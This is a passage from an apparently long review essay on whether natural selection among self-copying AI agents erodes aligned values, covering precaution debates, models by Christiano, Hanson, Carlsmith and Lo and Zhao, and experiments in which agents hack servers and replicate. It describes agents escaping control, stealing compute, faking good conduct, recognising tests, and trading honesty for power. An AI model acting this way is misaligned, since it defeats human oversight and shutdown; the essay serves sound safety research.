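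He also rejects the claim that selecting for intelligence must weaken human control. Chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. The comparison has limits, since a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent may be able to run code and spend money.

The two sides interpret the same research differently when judging how close the danger is. In an experimental system called the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code, and some of the new versions become parents of the next. Müller and his co-authors see such techniques as moving closer to an ecosystem setting. Boudry replies that scores on coding tests chosen by people largely determine which agents reproduce. He is right that this is still a breeder setting, although the system automates much of the breeder's work.

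Müller and colleagues published their reply to Boudry on 2 July but did not address his point about many breeders. They appealed instead to the precautionary principle, arguing that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. They also cited two experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, one of them by exploiting security flaws. The agents in that experiment were instructed to break in, so it shows that they were able to do so, but not that they were inclined to. Müller and colleagues accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that the ability makes a move to the ecosystem setting possible.

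Boudry continues the argument on his own site in *What Does AI Want?*, where he writes that the precautionary principle counts the risks of a new technology but neglects the harm of going without it. During the COVID pandemic, Denmark and several other countries invoked the principle to suspend the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Boudry is open to a special rule for catastrophic and irreversible harms, but doubts that the intuitions of AI experts are good evidence of such a harm. He thinks these experts often attribute the drives of evolved animals to software.

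The dispute over precaution makes little difference to the most important proposal, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, because Boudry also supports it. The dispute matters more for measures with greater drawbacks, such as restricting models that have many legitimate uses but might one day become able to replicate.

In a separate letter published on 10 July, Rana and Singh proposed a way to measure how close a system is to evolving by itself. They want regulators to ask whether an agent and its surrounding software contain a working evolutionary loop, based on five properties. Three correspond to Lewontin's conditions: a source of variation, changes that persist in later versions, and pressures that favour some variants. The other two are whether the system can replicate or start new instances on its own, and whether it has access to browsers, cloud services, robots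 or other means of acting on the world.

Developers of high-impact agents would keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and model merges, much as breeders keep pedigrees. The proposed conditions for release include a ban on agents acquiring cloud resources on their own or deploying themselves without supervision. Developers would also have to run shutdown tests specified in advance and be able to revoke each variant.

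This would make part of the dispute easier to settle, since inspectors could check whether an agent can rent a server. But Rana and Singh do not say how much of each property should trigger controls. A customer-service agent that saves notes, revises its own instructions, receives user ratings and browses the web arguably has four of the five, and many people would consider it harmless. The ability to start new instances without permission seems far more important than the rest, because it removes the breeder's control over reproduction. Lineage records would help only where developers keep them honestly.

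Both sides agree that AI reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous. Boudry thinks it is bound to happen eventually, through accident or malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AIs helping to hunt down feral ones. Müller and his co-authors fear a worse outcome. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary, they warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for AIs that can escape control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts that this would make feral AI hard to eradicate, but doubts that it would end in catastrophe.

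They disagree more sharply about how near this is and how firmly people control reproduction now. Müller and his co-authors think public weights have already loosened that control, whereas Boudry sees each new user as another breeder. The right description depends on whether the user can still stop the copies. A hobbyist who runs a modified model on a home computer can delete it. A user who gives an agent money and lets it rent servers for copies of itself may not be able to find them all, and the agent could then keep spreading without anyone choosing it again.

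## The case that instilled values can survive competition

Boudry and Friederich assume that people choose which AIs get copied. If people lost that control and agents spread by winning compute for themselves, Hendrycks would expect the agents to lose any value that doesn't help them spread. Several writers on the long-term future think he is wrong about agents that plan ahead. An agent that wants something in the distant future has good reason to act like a pure replicator in the meantime, and selection cannot remove a value that makes no difference to how fast an agent spreads.

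### Putting a goal off

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, imagines one party that wants to fill the universe with happy people and another that wants to fill it with copies of itself. The first party would be foolish to start making people happy immediately while its rival took everything else. Instead, it would gather resources just as fast, or join with others to stop the rival, and spend its share on happy people later.

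The same reasoning applies to compute. Suppose two lineages each hold half of a pool of 10,000 instances. One cares only about replicating, and the other wants to do medical research. If the second uses 1% of its compute for research in every cycle, its share of the pool falls to about 27% after 100 cycles, and it has done about 3,800 instance-cycles of research (an instance-cycle is one instance running for one cycle). If it puts off all research for 100 cycles and the competition then ends, it still has 5,000 instances and can do more research in the next cycle than it would have done over the previous 100.

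While the goal is on hold, its covariance with fitness is zero, so the selection term in the Price equation cannot make it less common. The goal also takes almost no space to store. A few pages of instructions take up kilobytes, compared with hundreds of gigabytes for a large model's weights.

Evolution has not worked this way so far, and *Why might the future be good?* offers two explanations. Animals rarely plan towards distant goals, so evolution selected for immediate appetites that happened to produce offspring. Reproduction also fails to pass on values accurately. Parents cannot copy their convictions into their children, and a charitable foundation can grow only by hiring staff, so its values gradually drift back towards those of the people available to hire. An AI that planned over long periods and copied itself exactly would have neither problem.

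Christiano concludes that selection among such agents favours patience, much as investors who reinvest their returns end up richer than those who spend them. But patience protects bad long-term goals as well as good ones. He is hopeful because he thinks people's long-term preferences are mostly altruistic, but this helps only if the competing agents share those preferences.

A reader objected in the comments that the stable planners people can build in time may be too inefficient to survive against other designs. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future looks weak in the long run and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. He accepted that values might change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, a possibility his argument had not addressed. He put the chance that people would handle this problem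 above 50% but below 90%.

Permanent victories may be easier to win in a contest for compute. A fast, simple replicator that fills every available machine has beaten the planners, even if its prospects over the next thousand years are poor. A planner could leave copies of its weights in cheap storage, but somebody would have to run them again.

Deferral also requires the competition to end, because an agent that must keep pace forever never gets to pursue its goal. Competition between colonists in space would end when they ran out of places they could reach. On Earth, companies keep building data centres, so the competition would end only if one lineage or coalition won, or if there were an agreement to stop.

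### Copying a goal exactly

Postponing a goal is useful only if the goal is still intact when the time comes to pursue it. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI as capable as people could preserve a detailed set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

Storing an agent's values accurately is the easier part of preserving them. Computers hold data as discrete numbers, so they can compare several copies and use the version most of them share. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given position, the majority will be wrong there about three times in a trillion. Error-correcting codes achieve similar reliability with less storage. The copies also need to be far apart, because an earthquake can destroy every copy in a building at once.

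Value changes caused by learning are harder to prevent. An agent has to learn to act competently, and what it learns can change its values even if the hardware never makes an error. This is most likely if an AI's goals are bound up with its habits of thought, as people's seem to be. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes several remedies for an institution run by AIs. The institution could start fresh copies of the original AI for important decisions, brief them in different ways and see whether they agree. It could also reset its working agents often, and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. A very cautious institution could even forbid the kinds of philosophical inquiry that might unsettle its agents. According to the paper, it is more likely than not that these methods could remove practically all internal drift.

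But this institution has already won and has no serious rivals, so it can use slow and wasteful methods that a competing lineage cannot. Checking a copied file takes very little compute, but having three instances make every decision triples the compute needed. Even if a lineage did this for only one decision in a hundred, it would use about 2% more compute than a rival that never did. In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists the resources spent on preventing value drift among the possible handicaps of good values, because agents that don't mind drifting can use those resources for something else.

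Exact copying also does not help a lineage that is losing. Lineage A lost even though both it and lineage B copied themselves faithfully. Exact copying brings the transmission term of the Price equation close to zero but does not change the selection term.

### A frontier without owners

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a competition severe enough to leave nothing for any other purpose. Interstellar colonists send "seeds" to new star systems. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty system, so the first seed to land gets it. The colonists' values vary or can change, each colony decides for itself, and the expansion continues for a very long time. The number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next system is

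G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources the colony has built up after fixed costs, C is the cost of launching a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. At the leading edge of the expansion, G settles at 1. If it were higher, some colonists could leave sooner or fly further without dying out, and they would become the new leading edge.

Suppose a colony at the edge of an expansion has enough resources to launch 1,000 seeds, and one seed in 1,000 survives. If the colony uses 5% of its resources for art, it launches 950 seeds and leaves 0.95 successors on average. After 14 generations, the expected size of its line is about half the original, unless it slows down and drops behind. Hanson, an economist, concludes that colonists at the edge will mainly value whatever keeps them there. He compares the expansion to a wildfire that consumes the easy fuel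 and moves on.

Christiano's patient colonists could also survive at this edge, because they would launch all 1,000 seeds. Once they fell behind, they would settle down and pursue the goal they had postponed, whereas Hanson expects stragglers to keep chasing the edge to the extent that they retain their ancestors' preferences. Both kinds of colonist would behave the same way at the edge, so selection there wouldn't favor either, and the model doesn't show which would be more common. Hanson leaves property rights, coordination and changes in the stragglers' preferences to later research.

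Unlike an empty star system, most compute has an owner, who can charge for it or refuse to supply it. Badly secured servers are more like Hanson's frontier, since the first agent to break in may be able to keep the others out.

### Agreeing to stop

When a race leaves every competitor worse off, they all have a reason to end it. Carlsmith calls such races negative-sum and is optimistic about avoiding many of them. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, so both gain from a treaty they can trust. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that rivals could create that trust by jointly designing an AI that embodies their compromise and giving it the power to enforce the terms. Lineages competing for compute could agree on fixed shares. A lineage guaranteed a tenth of the pool could start on its goal at once, however fast its rivals could replicate.

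Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, also thinks the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Biology is not an encouraging precedent, because genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but on larger scales there is mostly competition.

Enforcement would be difficult because a single agent that replicates outside the agreement could undermine it. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up. The institution would watch everyone else closely enough to stop them building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution. The same methods could preserve a tyranny. Carlsmith compares this kind of control to Cronus eating his children so that they could not overthrow him. He worries about stagnation and totalitarian rule,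 but thinks the best futures probably require restraining competition a good deal.

### Rivals that enjoy the race

An agreement to limit competition doesn't work with a rival that likes competing. Carlsmith makes this point against the "strategy-stealing assumption", Christiano's term for the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do and so have no inherent disadvantage. His counterexample is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose an agent can reach the next galaxy 1% faster by burning up the one it is in. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy, even for making paperclips, would prefer not to burn it, and could agree with similar agents that none of them would. A locust-like agent is happy to burn it, so it has no reason to join that agreement.

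In a market for compute, a locust would be a lineage that buys servers at any price. It would outbid a lineage that wants to do research, which would stop bidding once the price left it nothing for the research.

Carlsmith admits that choosing this opponent is a bit of a cheat, and that real competition might never produce one. But he also sees a gradual pressure toward one, since an agent that comes to value growth slightly more for its own sake may gain a slight advantage. This pressure would produce Hendrycks's fitness convergence if nothing stopped it.

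Much depends on how easily agents can defend what they hold. If defence is easy, locusts can take only what nobody has claimed, and other agents can start on their goals early. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that defenders will have the advantage in space, and so expects unrestrained locusts to destroy only about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about space warfare. For agents on Earth, the equivalent question is whether securing a server takes fewer resources than breaking into it.

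### Limits on conduct cannot wait

An agent can postpone medical research for a hundred cycles, but it can't postpone honesty in the same way, because if it lies during those cycles, it has already been dishonest. Likewise, an agent that refuses to use stolen compute has to do without it now, while its rivals are using theirs. Carlsmith includes such rules, which philosophers call deontological constraints, among the ways that good values could be a competitive disadvantage.

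Many of the values developers instil are rules for whatever the model is doing at the moment, such as telling the truth, refusing to help with weapons, staying within its permissions and letting people switch it off. Few of them describe an outcome the model should eventually bring about.

Some goals also require work that an agent cannot put off. An agent that wants people to flourish in a thousand years has to make sure humanity survives until then, which means people must have food, electricity and protection throughout the competition. Carlsmith calls this a unique vulnerability of good values, since a rival that wants paperclips has nothing comparable to protect.

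A planner could turn a limit on its behavior into a goal. For example, it could replace a rule against lying with the goal of minimizing lies over the whole future, and then lie freely now to gain the power to prevent lies later. Such an agent might compete on equal terms with the dishonest ones, but its developers wanted an agent that doesn't lie. Competition among capable planners could therefore preserve their long-term aims while removing the limits on how they pursue them, unless somebody offsets the disadvantage of keeping those limits.

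### Why scarcity makes a small cost large

A limit on conduct may reduce a lineage's compute by very little. Whether the lineage can withstand this loss depends on how much compute it has left after running its existing instances.

Suppose each instance earns 100 units of compute per cycle, uses part of that to run, and uses the rest to make copies of itself. Each copy requires 10 units, and one instance in ten fails every cycle. A limit on conduct, such as refusing stolen compute, leaves an instance with 1 unit less per cycle. The growth factors below are the number of instances after one cycle per starting instance.

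| Running cost per instance | Growth factor without the limit | Growth factor with the limit | Relative loss per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 1.7% |
| 90 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 5.3% |
| 97 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 8.3% |
| 99 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 10% |

When compute is cheap, both lineages grow quickly and the limit hardly matters. As they fill the available machines, they bid up the price of compute until running an instance costs 99 units. The unrestrained lineage then has 1 unit left, just enough to replace its failed instances. The restrained lineage spends that unit on its limit and replaces nothing, so it shrinks by 10% per cycle. At that price, a limit that uses 1% of income is as much of a disadvantage as lineage A's 10% overhead.

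The size of the effect depends on the cost of copying. If a new copy cost 100 units instead of 10, the price of compute would stop rising at 90, and the restrained lineage would lose only 1% per cycle from the same limit. A small surplus buys more copies when copying is cheap. Software is usually cheap to copy, but an agent that has to find, rent and set up a new server for each copy may pay considerably more.

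The lineage that postpones medical research spends no compute on that goal until it starts work, whatever the price of compute. But planning itself takes compute. If the foresight needed to defer a goal uses 1 unit per cycle and earns nothing back, it disadvantages the lineage as much as the limit in the table does. Christiano's argument therefore holds only if planning gains or saves at least as much compute as it uses, by helping the agent find compute or avoid mistakes.

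### How to tell whether agents defer

Christiano, Hanson and Carlsmith argue from theory, and none of them reports an experiment on whether agents defer their goals. An experimenter could test this by giving agents a goal and a compute budget, letting them compete for many cycles, and varying when the competition ends. Agents that defer should use their compute to grow at first and switch to their goal near the end, and they should switch later if the competition ends later. Agents that can't plan would work on the goal throughout. Agents that had come to value growth for its own sake would keep growing after they no longer had to.

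A second test would compare growth rates. If deferral works, otherwise identical lineages with different long-term goals should grow equally fast. Adding a limit on conduct to some of them would show how much the limit slows growth, and whether the effect increases as compute becomes scarcer. The experiment would have to run for many generations, with agents learning and being altered along the way, because a goal that survives copying may still be lost through repeated fine-tuning.

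Until the competition ends, an agent that has postponed a good goal behaves just like an agent with a bad goal or no goal. In each case, the agent gathers compute, makes copies of itself and perhaps promises to help people later. Researchers could stage an end to the competition, but the agent might recognise the test and spend its compute on the good goal only to pass. To find out earlier, they would have to read the agent's plans from its internal workings, and then check that it carried them out when it had the chance.

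## The case that dependence on people can favour alignment

Good conduct would be less of a handicap if people rewarded it. People still control most of the resources that agents need, and they could give more help to the agents that help them. Samuel Butler relied on roughly this idea when he guessed that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on them. Lo and Zhao turned the idea into a mathematical model in November 2026, and it only partly supports Butler. Dependence can favour AI that serves people only if people give more help to the AIs that served them than to those that didn't.

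In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance in the model (a fixed amount of compute) can put everything it earns into making more instances, which Lo and Zhao call self-directed behaviour. Or it can provide a service to people, such as public-health work, and give up a fraction c of its normal growth. They call this aligned behaviour, whatever the AI's motives. Each instance takes the aligned action with probability f, which its copies inherit. In a large lineage with f = 0.2, a fifth of the instances serve people in any given cycle.

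Most cycles are normal, but with probability p a shock strikes every instance at once. It might be a flaw in the shared weights, an energy shortage or a coordinated shutdown. People then restore aligned instances with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. At s = 1 they never make a mistake, and at s = 0.5 they ignore conduct altogether. An instance that people restore gets hH copies in the next cycle. Every instance also gets hA copies from the lineage's own ability to recover. If m is the number of copies that a self-directed instance leaves after a normal cycle, the averages are:

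| | After a shock | After a normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | s × hH + hA | m × (1 − c) |
| Self-directed instance | (1 − s) × hH + hA | m |

Aligned instances do worse in normal cycles, and they do better after shocks as long as s is above 0.5.

### Why a mixed lineage can outgrow a pure one

Suppose shocks come in 2% of cycles, the normal growth factor m is 1.5, and service reduces it by 10%. After a shock, people restore one copy of each aligned instance and no others, and the lineage cannot restore itself. In an average cycle, a wholly self-directed lineage leaves 1.47 copies per instance, a lineage with a fifth of its instances aligned leaves 1.44, and a wholly aligned one leaves 1.34. The first shock wipes out the self-directed lineage, even though it has the highest average.

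The average is misleading because growth multiplies from one cycle to the next, so a single cycle with no survivors erases all earlier growth. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021) credits Lewontin and Cohen (1969) with the general result that a population's long-run growth follows the arithmetic mean when individuals face separate risks and the geometric mean when they all face the same risk. Equivalently, selection under shared risk maximises the expected logarithm of growth.

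Over 100 cycles with two shocks, the mixed lineage grows by a factor of 1.47 in each of the 98 normal cycles and shrinks to a fifth of its size in each shock. The wholly aligned lineage grows by a factor of 1.35 in each normal cycle and stays the same size in each shock. If they start at equal size, the mixed lineage ends up about 170 times as large as the wholly aligned one.

The model extends *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012), which simulates animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. Each generation has a 75% chance of being sunny, in which case each valley nest yields three offspring and each plateau nest none. If it rains, the valley floods and the results are reversed. A line of animals that always chose the valley grew from 10 to 15.9 million in 13 generations, while a line that chose it 75% of the time reached only 31,149.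 It rained in the fourteenth generation, and the all-valley line died out. By the twenty-fifth, the mixed line numbered 174 million.

Mixing aligned and unaligned instances protects a lineage only if it has many copies. In a lineage of ten instances, each aligned with probability 0.2, there is an 11% chance that none is aligned when a shock arrives. Long-run growth rates don't account for this risk of dying out early. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) adds extinction risk to a model of competing lineages and still finds support for using expected log growth, but it also cites conditions under which selection favours strategies that make extinction more likely.

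### How much alignment selection favours

Write r = 2s − 1 for the gap between an aligned instance's chance of restoration and a self-directed one's. If people offer nothing except restoration, the lineage's expected log growth is

p × log[(1 − s)hH + hA + f r hH] + (1 − p) × log[m(1 − cf)]

With perfect targeting and no self-restoration, the first bracket is f × hH. A small increase in f then raises the shock term at the rate p/f and lowers the normal term at the rate (1 − p)c/(1 − cf). These rates are equal at f = p/c, which is 0.02/0.10, or 20%. A lineage with that share gives up 20% of 10%, or 2%, of its normal growth, which matches the 2% risk of a shock.

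The general result, held between 0 and 1, is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

Here f* is the aligned share that grows fastest in the long run. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. The second subtracts the help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, since nobody needs to buy insurance that people also hand out free. The third subtracts the lineage's ability to look after itself. For p = 0.02 and c = 0.10 the formula gives:

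| Targeting accuracy (s) | No self-restoration | hA is 10% of hH | hA is 20% of hH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These conditions are hard to meet. Selection stops favouring any alignment once people's accuracy falls below about 86%, even if the AI cannot recover at all without them. It also stops once the lineage's own capacity reaches about a fifth of people's, however accurate people are.

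If people restore every instance regardless of conduct, the selected share is zero. Service might make people richer, and they might then build more data centres, but rival lineages would run in those data centres too. The lineage that provided the service would have done the work for a benefit that its competitors share. Butler's argument therefore fails if people treat helpful and unhelpful machines alike, because even total dependence on people then gives an AI no reason to serve them.

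### Rewards in normal times

People can also reward good conduct between shocks, with money, data or hardware. Let B be the reward as a fraction of normal growth. Aligned instances receive it with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s, so aligned behaviour earns an extra rB on average. Lo and Zhao prove that selection favours full alignment whenever people target at all (s above 0.5) and

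rB ≥ c

An aligned instance then does at least as well as a self-directed one in normal cycles and better in shocks. If alignment reduces normal growth by 10%, the reward has to be about 11% of normal growth when targeting is 95% accurate, and 20% when it is 75% accurate.

The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule for help between relatives, which Hendrycks used to argue that AIs would favour one another over people. Lo and Zhao's version replaces relatedness with r, a measure of how well people tell helpful instances from unhelpful ones. Unlike kinship with a model, r is something people can raise by evaluating AI more carefully.

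Smaller rewards help too. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10, perfect targeting and no self-restoration, a reward of 5% doubles the selected share to 40%. A reward of 8% is enough for full alignment, because protection against shocks offsets the rest of the cost.

Cowen complained that arguments like Hendrycks's left out people's habit of rewarding the AIs that please them, and B models that habit formally. Agents are also paid for useful work every day, while disasters that disable a whole model family are rare, so rewards look like the more practical way to sustain alignment. But agents that please their users without helping them are rewarded too, and the more of them there are, the closer r is to zero.

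### How the advantage disappears

A lineage could put some of its normal growth into its own means of recovery, such as spare hardware, and less into serving people. Suppose again that targeting is perfect, that people restore one copy per aligned instance, and that c is 0.10. By giving up 1% of its growth, a lineage can make a tenth of its instances aligned, and people will restore that tenth after a shock. If putting the same 1% into its own hardware would restore more than a tenth of its instances, selection favours the hardware.

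The fastest-growing lineage puts no resources into its own recovery below the break-even point, and none into service above it. A modest technical improvement could therefore remove the incentive to serve people, though the population would take time to respond. When self-restoration improves without using the lineage's resources, the favoured share declines gradually, as in the table.

Alignment can also disappear without any new technology, because people can restore a smaller share of AI instances as the population grows. Suppose people can restore at most 10,000 instances per shock, and the AI can restore 5% of its own. With 20,000 instances, people's capacity is equivalent to 50% of the population, ten times the AI's own capacity, and selection favours about 10% alignment. This falls to zero at about 41,000 instances.

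Whether alignment comes back depends on whether the AI population can keep growing without people. Lo and Zhao simulated a population that could restore half of its instances after a shock, and alignment eventually disappeared for good. When the population could restore only 3 in 10,000, shocks repeatedly shrank it, and alignment returned each time.

A fixed supply of compute would limit this dilution. In the example above, alignment would survive if the machines could run only 20,000 instances, but disappear if they could run 50,000. Lo and Zhao's model has no such limit, so a population that can grow without help from people eventually outgrows whatever help people can give.

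The last threat comes from people, because someone has to check which agents behaved well, while everyone gains from the better behaviour that results. Lo and Zhao divide people into two hereditary types, those who target their help at agents that behaved well and those who restore AI at random. If everyone shares the benefits equally, the extra work of checking leaves the people who target with fewer descendants, and they die out. Targeting can spread if the people who do it keep enough of the benefit for themselves and make up a large enough share of the population at the start. At p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, with no self-restoration, more than 71% of people must target perfectly before selection favours any alignment.

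This is the least convincing part of the model as a forecast. People don't inherit the habit of auditing AI, and a change that spread through differences in birth rates would take centuries. But the free-rider problem doesn't depend on heredity. A company that pays for careful evaluations has higher costs than a rival that skips them, and the rival enjoys much of the same safety. Governments usually deal with such problems by making everybody pay, through taxes or regulation, but the model omits that option.

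### Enough alignment for people to survive

Selection might favour some alignment and still leave people worse off. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises the growth of the human population, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. In their model, an AI population that can outgrow people without their help eventually drives human numbers towards zero if its share of aligned behaviour is below a certain threshold.

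If AI's influence has no upper limit, the share of AI behaviour that must be aligned is h / (h + b), where h is the harm from a given amount of self-directed activity and b is the benefit from the same amount of aligned activity. If harm and benefit are equal, that share is half. The 20% that selection favours in the best case above would be enough only if aligned activity did more than four times as much good as the same amount of self-directed activity did harm.

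People fare better in Lo and Zhao's model when AI cannot restore itself at all, because an AI population that depends completely on people can harm them but cannot eliminate them. As the human population shrinks, so does its capacity to restore AI, and each shock cuts AI numbers more deeply. The pressure on people then eases and their numbers recover. Both populations went through this cycle in one simulation, in which targeting was 80% accurate.

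In the intermediate cases, chance can decide the outcome. Suppose AI can partly restore itself, and people's capacity to help grows with their numbers. A growing human population then makes alignment more valuable to AI, and more alignment helps the human population grow. But the AI population is also growing, and its harmful activity has a larger effect each generation. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 random sequences of shocks from the same starting point, with a required share of 32%. In 52% of them, the favoured share rose above that level within ten human generations, after which human growth never reverses in the model.

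Two of these runs differed only in their shocks. In one, five shocks to AI during the first human generation gave people more time, and they won in the fourth. In the other, only one shock struck, AI multiplied faster, and the human population declined. The 52% is not an estimate of the real odds, since Lo and Zhao chose settings such as a shock in 10% of cycles for illustration, and ten human generations would be 250 to 300 years.

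Chakraborty's *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (2026) also models mutual benefit between people and AI, and finds that too little or too much governance can undermine it. The model covers the stability of the relationship under given institutions but not competition between lineages, so it leaves open whether a helpful lineage would survive such competition.

### Copies that fail together but decide separately

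The insurance argument holds only if disasters hit many instances at once. If failures struck them one at a time, a large lineage would never lose everything at once, and the ordinary average of copies per cycle would determine which behaviour won. In the earlier example, an aligned instance gains an average of 0.02 copies per cycle from restoration and gives up about 0.15, so selection would favour having no aligned instances. Brennan and colleagues calculated intermediate cases for their example of the task and the rule of conduct, and found that the best amount of hedging falls as the copies' risks become more independent. The best share of copies on the task rises from 80% to about 88% if the copies face the same conditions only half the time, and to 97% if they do so one time in ten.

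The argument also assumes that instances choose independently, which is harder to accept. Copies with the same weights and similar instructions will often do the same thing in the same situation. Lo and Zhao examine the extreme case, in which a whole lineage acts as one, and find that selection then favours either full alignment or none. Under their formula, with p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, full alignment wins only if targeting is at least 99.4% accurate, whereas the threshold for some alignment is 86% when instances choose independently. Even with perfect targeting, full alignment loses once self-restoration exceeds about 0.6% of human capacity.

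The mixed lineage therefore depends on copies that fail together but decide separately, although shared weights make both their failures and their decisions more alike. Instances with different jobs and instructions might come close enough to meeting this condition, but ten thousand copies working on one problem under the same instructions probably would not.

Restoration raises a similar difficulty, because a developer whose model is disabled by a flaw in shared weights will probably repair the weights, which brings back helpful and unhelpful instances alike. In another part of their model, Lo and Zhao note that one software patch can serve every instance that depends on it. Within a lineage, that kind of help has an accuracy of 50%, and at that accuracy selection favours no alignment. People could still choose between whole model families after a disaster, but that is closer to the all-or-nothing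 case.

### Other assumptions that affect the result

Real agents would have more than two options. A lineage might help only the people who control the backups, or help only when trouble looks likely, and get most of the protection without helping everyone all the time. It might also fake good conduct. Lo and Zhao consider faking when they add penalties to the model, and find that alignment produced by penalties can erode once the penalties end.

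Selection takes time to move AI behaviour to the favoured share, but the race between people and AI assumes that the move is immediate. In separate simulations that began with mostly aligned populations, the median time to come within five percentage points of the favoured share ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations. Many of the races ended within ten human generations. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows that agents that learn, or search for better versions of themselves, could adjust much sooner. But such agents move towards whatever their evaluations measure, so if the evaluations are wrong, more searching takes them to the wrong behaviour faster.

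The bound p/c also depends on what counts as a cycle, as Lo and Zhao point out in a footnote. Suppose the chance of a shock is 2% a year and aligned behaviour reduces growth by 10% in every cycle. With yearly cycles, the bound is 20%. With quarterly cycles, the chance of a shock per cycle is about 0.5%, and the bound drops to 5%. If faster replication also reduced the growth lost to each round of service in proportion, the bound would stay at roughly 20%. Otherwise, this kind of insurance is worth least to the fastest replicators.

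Scarce compute also weakens selection for alignment. In the earlier example, the limit on conduct reduced growth by 1.7% when compute was cheap and by 10% when it was expensive. With a 2% chance of a shock, perfect targeting and no self-restoration, selection would favour full alignment at the smaller reduction but only 20% alignment at the larger one. Lo and Zhao hold this reduction, c, constant, so their model leaves out the effect of scarcity.

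Nobody has measured the quantities in the model. Lo and Zhao say they have no record of past events to estimate p, the chance of a failure that eliminates all instances except those someone restores. To see how much the numbers matter, they drew 400,000 random combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, such as shocks in 0.1% to 5% of cycles and costs of 2% to 50%. They assumed no self-restoration, an assumption that favours alignment. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of the draws and enough for human survival in 2.4%. Much more accurate targeting raised the second figure to 10.4%. A reward worth 20% of normal growth, with no improvement in targeting, raised it to 36.4%.

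## Whether AI agents can already replicate, vary and pass on traits

The formal models assume a population of agents that copy themselves, differ from one another and pass on their differences. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether real AI agents can do these things. The evidence is strongest for copying and weakest for competition, in which one kind of agent takes compute from another because it replicates better.

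### Copying

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on RepliBench, a benchmark that divides self-replication into four areas, with 86 tasks in all: getting resources, smuggling out a model's weights, setting up a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there for a long time. The models succeeded on many of the tasks and were improving rapidly, but the team did not yet see a credible threat of self-replication. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, models did well at obtaining compute, for example through cloud providers' interfaces, but badly at installing themselves on it and keeping their access. The institute also cautioned that an agent might pass every task and still fail to carry out the whole sequence.

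Palisade Research tested the whole sequence, from breaking into a server to installing a working copy there, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026). Each agent received a single prompt to do this, and no one intervened afterward.

| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
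| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | itself | 6–19% |

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights private, so Palisade had their models install Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Claude's 81% therefore measures how well it can install another company's model. Qwen3.6-27B's 33% is better evidence of self-replication, and that model needs only one data-centre GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI). The larger Qwen did worse, but it was an earlier version with a different harness, so size may not be the reason.

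Copies can also make copies. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a run in which an agent based on Qwen 3.6 moved between computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and left a copy in each country. The chain of four machines took 2 hours 41 minutes. Anyone trying to shut down such an agent might need help from the authorities in all four countries.

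Palisade had planted security flaws in the target machines. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, said the test environments were "like soft jelly". The success rates are therefore a poor guide to success on a well-defended network. Their change over time is more informative. Casanova-Mazet, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, points out that success rose within a year from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

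A month later, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) reported a longer test in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. In each of 15 runs, they released an agent into a sealed network of 33 virtual machines and left it alone for seven days. On average, the agent spread to 20.4 machines. The longest line of descent in a run averaged about five generations and reached seven at most. The agent ran an unmodified open-weight model. As it took over machines with GPUs, it moved its reasoning onto them, and by the end it was running largely on stolen compute.

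These conditions also made replication easier, because every machine had at least one planted weakness and none had active defences. Many of the copies were incomplete, because a machine without a GPU could not run the model and had to send its questions to one that could. Under a strict definition of self-replication, which requires a copy of the weights, only the copies on GPU machines count. But those copies did not depend on the original, and no developer could have cut them off by withdrawing a model.

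### Anthropic's test on household devices

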